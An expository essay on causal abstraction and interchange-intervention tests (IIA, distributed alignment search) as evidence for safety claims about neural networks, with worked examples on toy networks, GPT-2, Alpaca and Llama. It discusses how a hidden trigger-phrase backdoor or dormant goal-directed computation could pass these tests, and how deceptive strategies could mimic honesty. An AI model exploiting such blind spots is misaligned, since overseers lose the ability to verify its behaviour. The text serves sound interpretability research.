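# Causal abstraction as a way to verify safety-relevant properties of neural networks

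## What is causal abstraction, and which safety claims could it check?

Causal abstraction is a mathematical account of when a simple description of a complicated system correctly describes its causes and effects. It comes from the theory of causality, and researchers have applied it to weather patterns and human brains as well as to neural networks. For a neural network, the system is a trained model with millions or billions of numerical weights, and the description is an algorithm a person could write in a few lines. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of its steps has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network.

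Causal abstraction belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's outputs by the workings of its internal parts. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can trace every multiplication from input to output, but this does little to answer practical questions. An introduction to causal abstraction from the Stanford AI Lab lists "Is it safe to deploy?" among the questions such a trace leaves open. Behavioural tests also leave that question partly open, because a model can pass them in a way that works on the test inputs but fails on others.

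*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to test how a network computes its output. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, looks for the parts of the network that might hold its intermediate results, and alters those parts to see whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

### Networks, algorithms and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule that sets each variable's value based on the values of others. Neural networks and algorithms can both be described this way. In a neural network, each neuron is a variable, and its rule is to multiply each signal from earlier neurons by a weight, add up the results, and pass the total through a fixed function. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues uses a network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z. The high-level model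 (the simple causal model, or algorithm, that the network supposedly implements) first computes S = x + y and then adds z.

An intervention sets an internal variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. Economists and neuroscientists can seldom do this cleanly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), the fullest statement of the theory, points out that on a neural network it takes a few lines of code and gives perfect control. Choosing the value is harder, because an arbitrary number might put the network in a state that corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. An interchange intervention copies the value from another run of the same network. The base input is the one the network is processing, and the source input is the one that supplies the copied value.

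If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), the algorithm's partial sum on the source input is 4 + 5 = 9. Putting that 9 into the base run makes the algorithm return 9 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis is that the network keeps its partial sum at some location L in its hidden layer. To test it, the experimenter runs the source input, records the state of L, and then runs the base input with that state pasted over L. If the network outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. An output of 6 would suggest that L has no effect on the output, 9 that L holds only the first number (4 + 2 + 3), and 15 that L already holds the complete total. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish these cases, because the unmodified network adds correctly in all of them.

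Many papers call the same operation activation patching, and *Parasite Features* (2026) calls it a "source-to-base intervention". It differs from probing, an older technique in which researchers train a small classifier to predict some quantity from a network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. The 2021 paper constructs a small network in which a probe succeeds on information the network doesn't use.

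Each interchange test presupposes a claim about where in the network to look, and the alignment map makes that claim explicit. It pairs each variable of the high-level model with a part of the network's internal state, and the values of that part with values of the variable. ("Alignment" here does not mean aligning AI to human values.) Researchers rarely write out the pairing of values by hand. The 2023 theory paper builds it from ordinary runs. The state of L when the network processes (4, 5, 6) stands for "partial sum = 9", because the algorithm computes 9 on that input. If two inputs leave L in the same state but the algorithm assigns them different partial sums, the construction breaks down and the abstraction fails. The formal definition also lets an analyst leave any amount of the network unmapped, as long as the remaining pairings still work.

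### From exact abstraction to a score

Some notation helps here. Let H(b; V ← s) be the high-level model's output on base input b when its variable V takes the value it has on source input s. Let N(b; Z ← s) be the network's output on b when Z, the part of the network that the alignment map pairs with V, takes the value it has on s. Since a network produces a list of numbers, a fixed rule κ converts them into an answer, usually by picking the option with the highest number. In the version of Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network with respect to V if

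H(b; V ← s) = κ(N(b; Z ← s)) for every base input b and every source input s.

"Every" here applies only to a stated set of inputs. The condition is also weaker than the strongest notions of abstraction in the theory of causality, which require agreement under any intervention on the algorithm, because interchange tests cover only internal values that some input produces. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call these input-restricted interventions and observe that machine learning researchers typically use this weaker notion of abstraction.

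Trained networks seldom satisfy the equation everywhere, so researchers report how often it holds. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. With n possible inputs there are n² ordered pairs of base and source, and

IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) for which H(b; V ← s) = κ(N(b; Z ← s))) / n².

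An IIA of 1 over all pairs is the same as exact abstraction, but running every pair is feasible only for very small problems. In one worked example from the 2023 theory paper, an input consists of four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. That gives 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs for a swap of one variable, and 531,441 combinations for a swap of two variables from two separate sources. A language model has far too many combinations to run, so experimenters test a sample. The theory paper accordingly defines IIA as an average over a probability distribution of interventions. A score therefore depends on the network, the algorithm, the alignment map, and how the inputs and interventions are chosen.

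If the base and source are the same input, the intervention replaces a state with itself and changes nothing. On such pairs, according to the theory paper, IIA is ordinary input-output accuracy, measured against the high-level model's answers. All the information IIA adds beyond that accuracy comes from pairs in which the base and source differ.

### A network that is always right and still fails

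The 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues contains a network small enough to check by hand. It computes logical AND, which is True only if both inputs, p and q, are True. The high-level model copies p into a variable V1 and q into a variable V2, and outputs True if both are True. The network has two hidden units and treats True as 1 and False as 0:

h1 = 0.45p + 0.05q

h2 = 0.05p + 0.5q

output = h1 + h2 − 1, which counts as True only if it is above zero.

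The alignment map pairs V1 with h1 and V2 with h2. On the four possible inputs the network makes no mistakes.

| Input (p, q) | h1 | h2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True, True) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| (True, False) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| (False, True) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| (False, False) | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

Now take (False, True) as the base and (True, False) as the source, and swap the first variable. In the algorithm, V1 becomes True and V2 stays True, so the output is True. In the network, h1 becomes 0.45 and h2 stays at 0.50, so the output is −0.05, which counts as False and disagrees with the algorithm. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 tests. The network passes 26 of them, an IIA of 81.25 per cent.

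The small weights of 0.05 explain the failures. In the algorithm, V1 depends only on p and V2 only on q, but in the network each unit also depends slightly on the other input. The network needs these small contributions to answer correctly on (True, True). An interchange intervention can remove them by combining an h1 of 0.45 with an h2 of 0.50, a state that no ordinary input produces. The sum is then 0.95, and the network answers False where the algorithm answers True. So correct behaviour on every possible input does not establish that the network uses a particular algorithm.

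The 81.25 per cent also overstates the agreement. In eight of the 32 tests, base and source are the same input, so those tests only repeat the behavioural check. Of the other 24, the network passes the 18 in which the algorithm's answer is False and fails all six in which it is True. A broken network that always answered False would score 75 per cent. The 2022 paper suggests that the higher the IIA, the more justified we are in reasoning about the algorithm in place of the network. That seems fair as a rough rule for comparing hypotheses, but here such reasoning would mislead on every informative test where the answer should be True. Because IIA is an average, it can hide such failures. The theory paper mentions an older alternative, from Beckers and colleagues, that takes the largest discrepancy instead, which is closer to what a safety case needs. More recently, *Bucketing the Good Apples*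 (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into regions where an interpretation works and regions where it does not, instead of summarising all inputs with a single IIA.

The gap between behaviour and mechanism also appears beyond networks with two hidden units. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports an audit of 50 networks on a task with images of handwritten digits. The intended algorithm uses a digit's shape, but the images also vary in colour. Accuracy on held-out images of the usual kind could not show which features a network used. For networks in that audit, the intended algorithm mispredicted the effects of 52 per cent of the interventions that change at most two variables.

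### Distributed alignment search

A failed test can also mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a second AND network, whose hidden layer takes the two inputs and rotates them by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8.

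This network is also right on all four inputs, but it fails two of the 32 interchange tests when V1 is paired with h1 and V2 with h2. For example, with (False, True) as base and (True, True) as source, swapping h1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or False, where the algorithm gives True. The network still keeps p and q completely separate, but it stores them along two perpendicular directions that are tilted relative to the individual neurons. If we rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees, make the swap in the rotated coordinates, and then rotate forward again, all 32 tests pass.

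Earlier work had assumed that each variable occupies its own group of neurons, and had searched through candidate groups one by one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) drops the assumption and learns the directions. Suppose the hidden state h is a list of d numbers, and let R be a d-by-k matrix whose columns are k perpendicular directions of length one. The columns span a k-dimensional linear subspace of the possible states. To swap that subspace between two runs, compute

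h′ = h(b) + R Rᵀ (h(s) − h(b)),

where h(b) is the state on the base input and h(s) the state on the source input. The factor Rᵀ measures how far the two states differ along the chosen directions, and R turns that difference back into a change of the neurons. Along the k directions the new state h′ matches the source run, and in every perpendicular direction it matches the base run. In the rotated network a single direction, (0.94, 0.34), carries p. Swapping along it in the example above moves the hidden state to (0.60, 1.28), the output rises to 0.08, and the network answers True, as it should.

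To run DAS, a researcher fixes the high-level model, picks a layer of the network, and chooses the number of dimensions k for each variable. The researcher then assembles training examples, each with a base input, a source input, the variable to swap, and a label, which is the high-level model's answer after the swap. For each example, DAS runs both inputs through the network, applies the formula with the current R, finishes the base run from h′, and compares the output with the label. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights stay fixed. (Interchange intervention training, a related technique, adjusts the weights instead.) After training, the researcher measures the IIA that the learned R achieves.

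The 2023 DAS paper tried this on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. At the first hidden layer, with 16 neurons and eight dimensions per variable, DAS found a map with an IIA of 100 per cent for the algorithm that computes each pair's equality separately and then compares the results. An exhaustive search for the best pairing of variables with groups of neurons reached only 60 per cent. For the same algorithm, DAS did no better than chance at the third layer. It also did no better than chance at any layer for a rival algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object. These failures show that DAS does not succeed with every hypothesis. However, DAS optimised IIA, the same quantity the paper reports, and the paper's scores are the best of three runs on the data used to train the map.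 Later work, including that of Sutter and colleagues, measures IIA on held-out pairs.

DAS has since become a standard tool. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues with showing that it scales to large language models, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it, largely as described here, to Llama, Meta's family of language models. The restriction to linear subspaces matters. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm.

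### Indirect object identification

Many experiments on language models use a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), using unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They proposed that GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, solves the task in three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. They traced these steps to 26 attention heads, the components that move information from one word position to another.

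Interchange tests can use a simpler high-level model, in which A and B stand for the first two names in order of appearance. The names in the sentence above are Mary, John, John, and the answer is Mary, so the pattern is ABBA. If Mary gives the drink instead, the answer is John and the pattern is ABAB. Sutter and colleagues use an algorithm with one internal variable that records which pattern the sentence has. The algorithm outputs the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA.

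Here is a pair of sentences that could test it:

- Base: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (ABBA, answer Mary).
- Source: "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Juana gave it to" (ABAB, answer Kristi).

Copying the pattern variable from source to base changes the algorithm's answer from Mary to John. If the network also answers John when the experimenter copies the corresponding part of its state, that part seems to carry the pattern. If the network answers Kristi, that would suggest that the experimenter copied the answer itself. If it still answers Mary, that would suggest that the copied part plays no role in the choice.

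The task also shows how much the rule κ can hide. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, but the probability of the correct name averages only 49 per cent. About half of the probability goes to other continuations, and a test that compares only the two names will not detect what an intervention does to that half.

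### Three claims a safety reviewer might want checked

The DAS paper states that if an interpretable algorithm can faithfully explain a complex network, this "can provide guarantees about how the model will behave". A guarantee should hold for every input in a stated set, or with a stated probability over a stated distribution of inputs. It should also cover what the person relying on it needs to know, and a safety reviewer may need to know several different things.

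Developers might build an AI system to approve payments only if the account holder has authorised them. The high-level model has one internal variable, "authorised or not", which determines the output. A reviewer might ask whether the system actually uses that variable to decide, whether anything else inside it can also cause an approval, or whether it will behave acceptably once real customers and fraudsters use it.

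Interchange tests most directly address the claim that the model runs the intended algorithm. If copying the "authorised" state from one request into another flips refusals to approvals, and copying the opposite state flips them back, then something in that part of the network plays the role the algorithm gives to authorisation. This finding depends on the alignment map and on the level of detail in the high-level model. For example, the DAS paper studies a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It reports a perfect score for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the subspace aligned with this variable split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The subspace stored the two words, and the network had not yet computed the relation between them, even though the coarse hypothesis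 had passed every test.

The claim that the model runs nothing else that matters is of a different logical kind, because it denies that something exists. Suppose the payment system also contains a branch that approves any request with a certain phrase in the reference field. The phrase is a trigger, an input feature that switches on an otherwise inactive computation. If neither the base inputs nor the source inputs contain the phrase, the branch stays inactive in every run, and the IIA can reach 100 per cent over all the tested pairs. The alignment map can assign the branch to the parts of the network that have no counterpart in the algorithm. Wang and colleagues documented a harmless case of dormant machinery in GPT-2 small, where backup heads normally do not carry the name to the output but do so when the experimenter disables the heads that normally carry it. The worrying version is hidden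 goal-directed computation, which is internal processing that selects outputs for their expected effect on an objective the developers did not intend or do not know about.

Acceptable behaviour in deployment is a third claim, and neither of the other two guarantees it. A system could run only the authorisation algorithm and still approve forged authorisations, because the algorithm itself is too simple to detect them. Running the intended algorithm is also not necessary for good behaviour. The first AND network fails six interchange tests, but it answers all four of its possible inputs correctly, so it is safe to deploy for that purpose. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction says that when a model has perfect behaviour but imperfect IIA, the test has diagnosed a pressing problem, provided that conformity to the causal model is vital for safety or fairness. It is hard to see why conformity would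 be vital for a network whose inputs can all be listed.

If an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network over a set of inputs, the two give the same answer on every input in that set. This follows from the definition when the base and source are the same input. But establishing exact abstraction by testing requires running the network on each of those inputs, and checking the outputs alone would give the same guarantee with less work. A reviewer who looks inside the network hopes to learn about inputs that nobody has run. That requires a further premise, that the mechanism at work on the tested inputs is also at work on the rest.

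## How reliably does the test recognise the algorithm a model runs?

Researchers don't know in advance which algorithm a trained language model runs, so they can't tell whether an interchange test on it gives the right result. They can instead test a system that engineers designed, or whose laws scientists already understand, and check whether a true description scores differently from a false one.

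### Systems with a known answer

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten simulated systems of this kind in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They include a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network from the fly embryo, several electronic circuits and an early microprocessor, the MOS 6502. Each comes with an accepted high-level model, a handmade alignment map and at least one deliberately broken version. For a circuit that adds two-bit numbers, one broken version replaces an exclusive "or" (one or the other but not both) with an ordinary "or". Only one of the ten is a neural network, a small transformer. A compiler called Tracr produced its weights from a short program that ranks the numbers in a list, and the broken version ranks them in reverse.

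The researchers compared more than thirty metrics on these systems. Some use only the outputs, some measure how outputs change with the inputs, some, including probing, measure what information the internal states carry, and some rely on interventions on the system. The researchers scaled each metric from 0 (no error) to 1, and counted a verdict as correct if a valid description scored at most 0.10 or a broken one at least 0.15. Several information-theoretic metrics gave high error scores even to valid descriptions. Other metrics were usually right when they flagged a description as broken, but missed many broken ones. The metrics based on causal abstraction, which include IIA, had the highest AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen broken description gets a worse score than a randomly chosen valid one.

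This supports the general approach, but it is weaker evidence about internal mechanisms than it seems. In the Tracr transformer, the alignment map covers only the numbers in the list and their ranks, which are the network's inputs and outputs. For the microprocessor, it covers the registers before and after an instruction, but no individual gates or transistors. To reject the broken description in these systems, a metric only has to detect a wrong input-output rule, which ordinary testing could also do. Still, these systems have a known correct answer, which most existing benchmarks lack. Méloux and colleagues point out that SAEBench and RAVEL, two benchmarks for interpretability methods on language models, measure desirable properties such as how cleanly an intervention isolates one attribute. A method can do well on these and still recover the wrong causal structure.

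### Six broken explanations that give the right outputs

Six smaller experiments in the same study test mechanism more directly. In each, the broken high-level model matches the system's ordinary outputs and goes wrong only under certain interventions. The researchers ran each comparison 100 times and checked whether a metric's scores for the valid and broken versions differed significantly. IIA detected two of the six problems.

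That result needs careful interpretation because it does not quite match the definition of an interchange intervention. The last column of the table shows which errors swapping internal values between runs should expose. The six models' equations are simple enough to work this out by hand.

| What is wrong with the high-level model | IIA, as reported | Interchange interventions, from the definition |
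|---|---|---|
| It ignores a resource that can scale the output | Missed | Missed |
| It ignores a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed |
| It gives an intermediate value the wrong size, and a later step compensates | Missed | Missed |
| It adds a causal link that the system lacks | Detected | Detected |
| It uses a wrong threshold, which matters only at a value no input produces | Detected | Missed |
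| It omits a causal link that the system has | Missed | Detected |

An interchange test should detect the omitted link. The system computes m = 2x + 1 and then y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the broken model computes y = 3x + 2 directly from x. Both give 2 when x is 0 and 5 when x is 1. If we copy m from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0, the system outputs 5, but the broken model still predicts 2 because m has no effect on y in that model. The test should miss the wrong threshold, which is wrong only when the intermediate variable is 1. That variable can in principle be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but real inputs only produce 0 or 2, so copying values between real runs can never produce a 1. Méloux and colleagues describe IIA as copying a state that realises a chosen high-level value, which may mean that their version can set the variable to 1. It is harder to see why their version misses the omitted link.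 The count is two out of six either way, but the reported pattern probably reflects one implementation rather than a property of every published IIA score.

I would not count all the misses as equally serious either.

When the broken model's intermediate value has the wrong size, the error is mostly a difference in naming. The system computes m = 2x and adds 3, while the broken model computes m = 3x, takes two thirds of it and adds 3. The two agree under every swap if the alignment map lets the state 2x stand for the value 3x, as it does when researchers build the map from ordinary runs. The difference in size matters only if m has a meaning outside the model, such as a dose or a price.

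The backup path matters much more for safety. In the broken model, the output y copies m. In the system, y is true if m is true or if exactly one of two other variables, a and b, is true. Both are false in every ordinary run, and the alignment map leaves them out, so swapping m never changes them. The payment system with a secret approval phrase has the same structure.

Méloux and colleagues propose a metric called the causal abstraction error (CAE) to detect such cases. It assigns random values to a random selection of high-level variables and finds a low-level state that the alignment map translates into those values. It then runs both models, measures how far apart the results are, and averages over many draws. In some draws it also overwrites the unmapped parts of the system with random values. Those parts should be irrelevant under the high-level model, so any resulting change in the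 output counts as an error. CAE detected all six problems, but without the overwriting step it missed the resource and the backup path.

CAE would be hard to apply to a language model. It needs a way to construct an internal state that matches any high-level value, whereas an interchange intervention only has to copy a state from another run. The overwriting step also assumes that nothing outside the map should affect the output. A language model relies heavily on its unmapped parts to produce a sensible answer, so putting random values there would damage the output even if the hypothesis were correct about the parts it covers. In most of the ten larger systems the map leaves nothing out, so the evidence for this step comes from only a few cases.

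About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the broken descriptions in the study, but most of the errors in them show up often. In a further experiment with Tracr transformers, the false description was wrong only when the first number in the list was the smallest. Longer lists trigger this error less often, so the number of interventions needed for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it was roughly 2.5 times the length of the list.

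### Four algorithms for a price check

Researchers don't know which algorithm a trained language model runs, so they test a hypothesis by comparing it with rivals. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, did this for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Wu's team gave the model a price range and an amount, and told it to answer "Yes" only if the amount lay within the range. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. The team used only ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because the model made too many errors outside those limits.

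They wrote down four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly:

- *Left boundary* records whether the amount is above the lower limit, and then checks the upper limit.
- *Left and right boundary* records the result of each check separately, and answers "Yes" if both succeed.
- *Mid-point distance* finds the middle of the range and asks whether the amount is within half the range's width of it.
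- *Bracket identity* stores the whole range as one item and compares the amount with it.

The algorithms give identical answers to ordinary questions, so only interventions can distinguish them. Suppose the base input asks whether $3.50 lies between $2 and $6, and the source input asks whether $7 lies between $5 and $9. Both answers are "Yes". The amount is above the lower limit in both runs, so copying the left-boundary variable from the source run into the base run leaves the answer as "Yes". Copying the stored range changes the answer to "No", because the algorithm now compares $3.50 with the range from $5 to $9. Copying the mid-point also gives "No", because $3.50 is too far from the source mid-point of $7.

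To look for these variables, the researchers extended DAS, which requires the user to choose how many directions each variable occupies. Alpaca's internal state at each word position has 4,096 dimensions, so trying every number is impractical. The extended version, Boundless DAS, learns the number of directions along with the directions themselves. The researchers applied it at seven of the model's 32 layers and at the word positions from the amount to the end of the prompt, and reported the best of three training runs. For comparison, they measured IIA with randomly chosen directions.

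| Algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with random directions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The gap between the algorithms is wider relative to the baselines than in the raw scores. The two boundary algorithms score 36 to 40 points above random directions, while the other two score only 10 to 12 points above. Some of that smaller gain may come from picking the best score among many locations and runs. The boundary variables also appeared in sensible places. Their scores were high around layer 10 shortly after the model had read the amount, and again at the last word position, where the model produces its answer. Each variable took up only 5 to 10 per cent of the dimensions.

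Wu and colleagues then checked whether the map had merely fitted the prompts used to train it. They trained a map for the left-boundary algorithm on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it without changes on the range $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first and 0.95 on the second. For the algorithm with both boundaries, IIA was 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the prompt and again when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Alpaca's own accuracy in those two settings was 0.84. As a control, they ran the method on a copy of LLaMA with random weights. IIA reached up to 0.69, about the score from always giving the most common answer, and fell to zero on the robustness checks.

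These checks make it unlikely that the boundary result is an accident of the prompts. But the scores do not fully support the paper's conclusion that Alpaca solves the task because it implements a simple algorithm with interpretable variables. An IIA of 0.86 leaves about one intervention in seven unexplained, and the formal result that the paper cites applies to an IIA of 100 per cent. The researchers note that even then, other correct descriptions may exist. The low scores for the rivals are also limited evidence, because the search started at the amount, which comes after the range in the prompt, and so could not find a representation of the range at the earlier words. The experiment does establish that, on this task and at these locations, a boundary check predicts the effects of interventions much better than a stored range or a mid-point does.

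### Base-10 addition in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026) is a more recent study of the same kind, with a wider range of interventions. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that language models represent the months in a circle, like the numbers on a clock face. The model might therefore start at August and move six places around the circle. Alternatively, it might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 into February.

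The researchers first used DAS to find three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. If the base input asks for two months after April and the source asks for six months after October, copying the starting month from the source should produce December, two months after October. They trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on another 512, using only questions the model answers correctly. They did the same for days of the week, hours of the day and plain addition.

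At layer 18, just before the block of neurons known as the MLP, IIA on the held-out pairs was between 93 and 99 per cent for both inputs in all three calendar and clock tasks. The answer itself became available to copy just after the MLP, with an IIA of 85.2 per cent for months, 98.3 for weekdays and 94.3 for hours. This suggests the model combines the two inputs there. In plain addition, the sum had an IIA of 96.6 per cent after the MLP, but the two inputs reached only 61.7 and 63.8 per cent before it, perhaps because the model had already begun to combine them.

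However, these scores do not distinguish the circle from the sum. Both hypotheses contain a starting month, an offset and an answer, and predict the same result for each of those swaps. To separate them, the researchers copied states between different tasks. If the model used a twelve-month circle, totals of 3 and 15 would both land on March and should be indistinguishable. When the researchers copied the relevant state from a month question into an addition prompt, the model gave different numbers for the two totals. It gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. In the opposite direction, copying the state for "6 + 8" into a month question should produce February. Such transfers worked at least 40 per cent of the time in all three tasks, and for months about as often as the unmodified model answers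 correctly.

The experiments that discriminate between the hypotheses have much lower success rates than the ones that don't, but they are better evidence because the circle hypothesis gives no reason to expect a 14. The headline IIA alone would mislead readers about which result supports base-10 addition.

A different kind of intervention, setting neurons to zero, supports the same conclusion. The researchers identified 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2 per cent of the total, that write to the directions DAS had found for the sum. Zeroing these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while zeroing all the others in that MLP left it at 86 per cent.

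The weekday results are less convincing. The numbers came out four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5, and the researchers adjusted their predictions to match. In another experiment, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as zero. They acknowledge that this is messy and that they do not understand how the model numbers the days. Adjusting the numbering to fit each experiment is a weaker test of the hypothesis than predicting the numbers in advance. The paper also does not establish how the model turns 14 into February, or test questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July". Its evidence therefore supports one step of an algorithm, at one layer, for questions that count forwards. The model often completes that step even when its final answer is wrong. For month questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the state into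 an addition prompt produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions.

### The distance from a price check to honesty

Both tasks are unusually easy to test. The answer is a single word or number, and a few lines of code can compute what it should be after any swap. DAS needs these computed answers as training labels. The researchers also had a short list of plausible algorithms to compare.

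Honesty has none of these features. A high-level model of it would need at least a variable for what the system represents as true, another for what it has reason to say, and a rule that produces an answer from the two. To label the training pairs, researchers would have to work out how an honest system should answer one question after an internal state is copied in from its processing of another, on every subject people might ask about. They could do this for a narrow substitute, such as true and false statements about capital cities, but a pass would then be evidence only about statements of that kind.

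Choosing rival hypotheses would also be harder in a test of honesty. The most worrying alternative to an honest system is one that says whatever its evaluators will believe, and the two give the same answer to most questions that evaluators can check. The month experiments were informative because the researchers thought of the circle hypothesis and found swaps for which it made a different prediction. To test for honesty, researchers would have to do the same for every dishonest strategy that matters, including those nobody has yet described.

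## Can a high score come from the mapping rather than the model?

The price-check and month experiments used linear alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible recoding of a layer's state, however complicated. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers use all of that freedom, almost any algorithm can pass the test, whatever the network does inside.

### A map that works like a lookup table

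Their theorem applies to any network and algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The inputs can form a list, even if the list never ends. Text qualifies, because every text is a finite string of symbols from a finite set.
- Different inputs always leave different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that leads to it without a tie.
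- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in an order that fits the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

If all five conditions hold, some reversible recoding of the layers makes the algorithm an exact abstraction of the network under every interchange intervention. The last condition limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that solve the network's task, but their intermediate steps can be arbitrary.

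These conditions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second condition with probability one, if we ignore rounding. They also found no two matching states among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network. The third condition can fail in models with large vocabularies, but apparently it seldom does.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. In the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, the algorithm computes the partial sum S = x + y. Each input produces a different state in the network's hidden layer, so the state identifies the input. The map recodes the layer so that each coordinate alone identifies the input, which is possible because there are far more real numbers than inputs. One coordinate represents S. To find the value of S, we use that coordinate to look up the input,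 then add x and y.

Copying that coordinate from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) produces a mixed code, with one coordinate that points to (4, 5, 6) and others that point to (1, 2, 3). No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the proof can pair it with any unused state of the network. The proof uses one from which the network outputs 12, because the algorithm's answer is 9 + 3. The third condition guarantees that such a state exists, and there are infinitely many because small changes to that state leave the answer the same.

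The network contributes only the ability to output 12 from some state, and whoever builds the table works out the 9 and the 12. The same method gives a perfect score to an algorithm that starts with y + z, or to one that starts with x − y and corrects for it later. The problem doesn't show up in the network's ordinary behaviour, because the recoding and its reversal cancel out when nothing is swapped.

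Nobody could write out such a table for a real language model, and Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting. The theorem proves that the map exists, but experiments are needed to test whether training would find anything like it.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, trained in the same way. They first tested it on the task from the original DAS study, in which a small network decides whether two pairs of objects match. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply at the third layer, as in the original study, but with the non-linear map it was close to perfect at every layer. This removed the apparent evidence about where the network keeps its variables. They then tried untrained networks with random weights. The best of five runs with the most complex map reached an IIA above 80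 per cent, where guessing gives about 50.

The results on indirect object identification are more striking. The experiments used four Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters and published checkpoints from throughout training. Only the two larger models ever learn the task. Yet before any training, non-linear maps aligned all four, with perfect IIA, to the algorithm that records whether a sentence has the ABAB or the ABBA pattern. An untrained network doesn't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the theorem doesn't cover this result.

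The map itself had probably learned the task. Each map trained for two passes over a million interventions, all labelled with the correct answer. For the smallest untrained model, the training error stayed flat for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly. Sutter and colleagues liken this to "grokking", the abrupt improvement that some networks show after a long plateau.

Flexible maps did not fit every algorithm, though. On the matching task, a rival algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object had an IIA near 50 per cent with every kind of map. The non-linear map could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples with an IIA above 99 per cent, but it never got above 55 per cent on the full training set of 1.28 million, probably because it lacked the capacity for the function that the theorem describes. The researchers also repeated the name task on five separately trained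 copies of the largest Pythia model. One copy had learned the task, but they found no good map for it. They suspected that they had not trained the map well enough, so a low score can also come from the map.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. Two of Sutter and colleagues' experiments support it.

In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues followed the largest Pythia model through training. The model began to learn the name task at around step 3,000. The most complex non-linear map scored nearly 100 per cent at every checkpoint, including those where the model could not do the task. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as a measurement of the model should. But it was sometimes higher than that accuracy, so part of even a linear map's score may come from the map rather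 than the model. Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn their intuition in favour of linear maps into a formal argument.

In the other experiment, it was known which algorithm each network ran. Let A, B and C each be true if a certain pair of objects is equal. The task is to answer "true" if A and B both hold, or if B and C both hold. One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes "A and B" and "B and C" separately and then checks whether either is true. Another, And-Or, first computes "A or C" and then checks whether B also holds. Interchange intervention training made one network run the first algorithm and another network run the second. Both algorithms were then tested on both networks. The table gives approximate IIA at the layer where the training had placed the variables.

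| Network trained to run | And-Or-And, linear map | And-Or, linear map | Either algorithm, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | 1.00 | 0.75 | Close to 1.00 |
| And-Or | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

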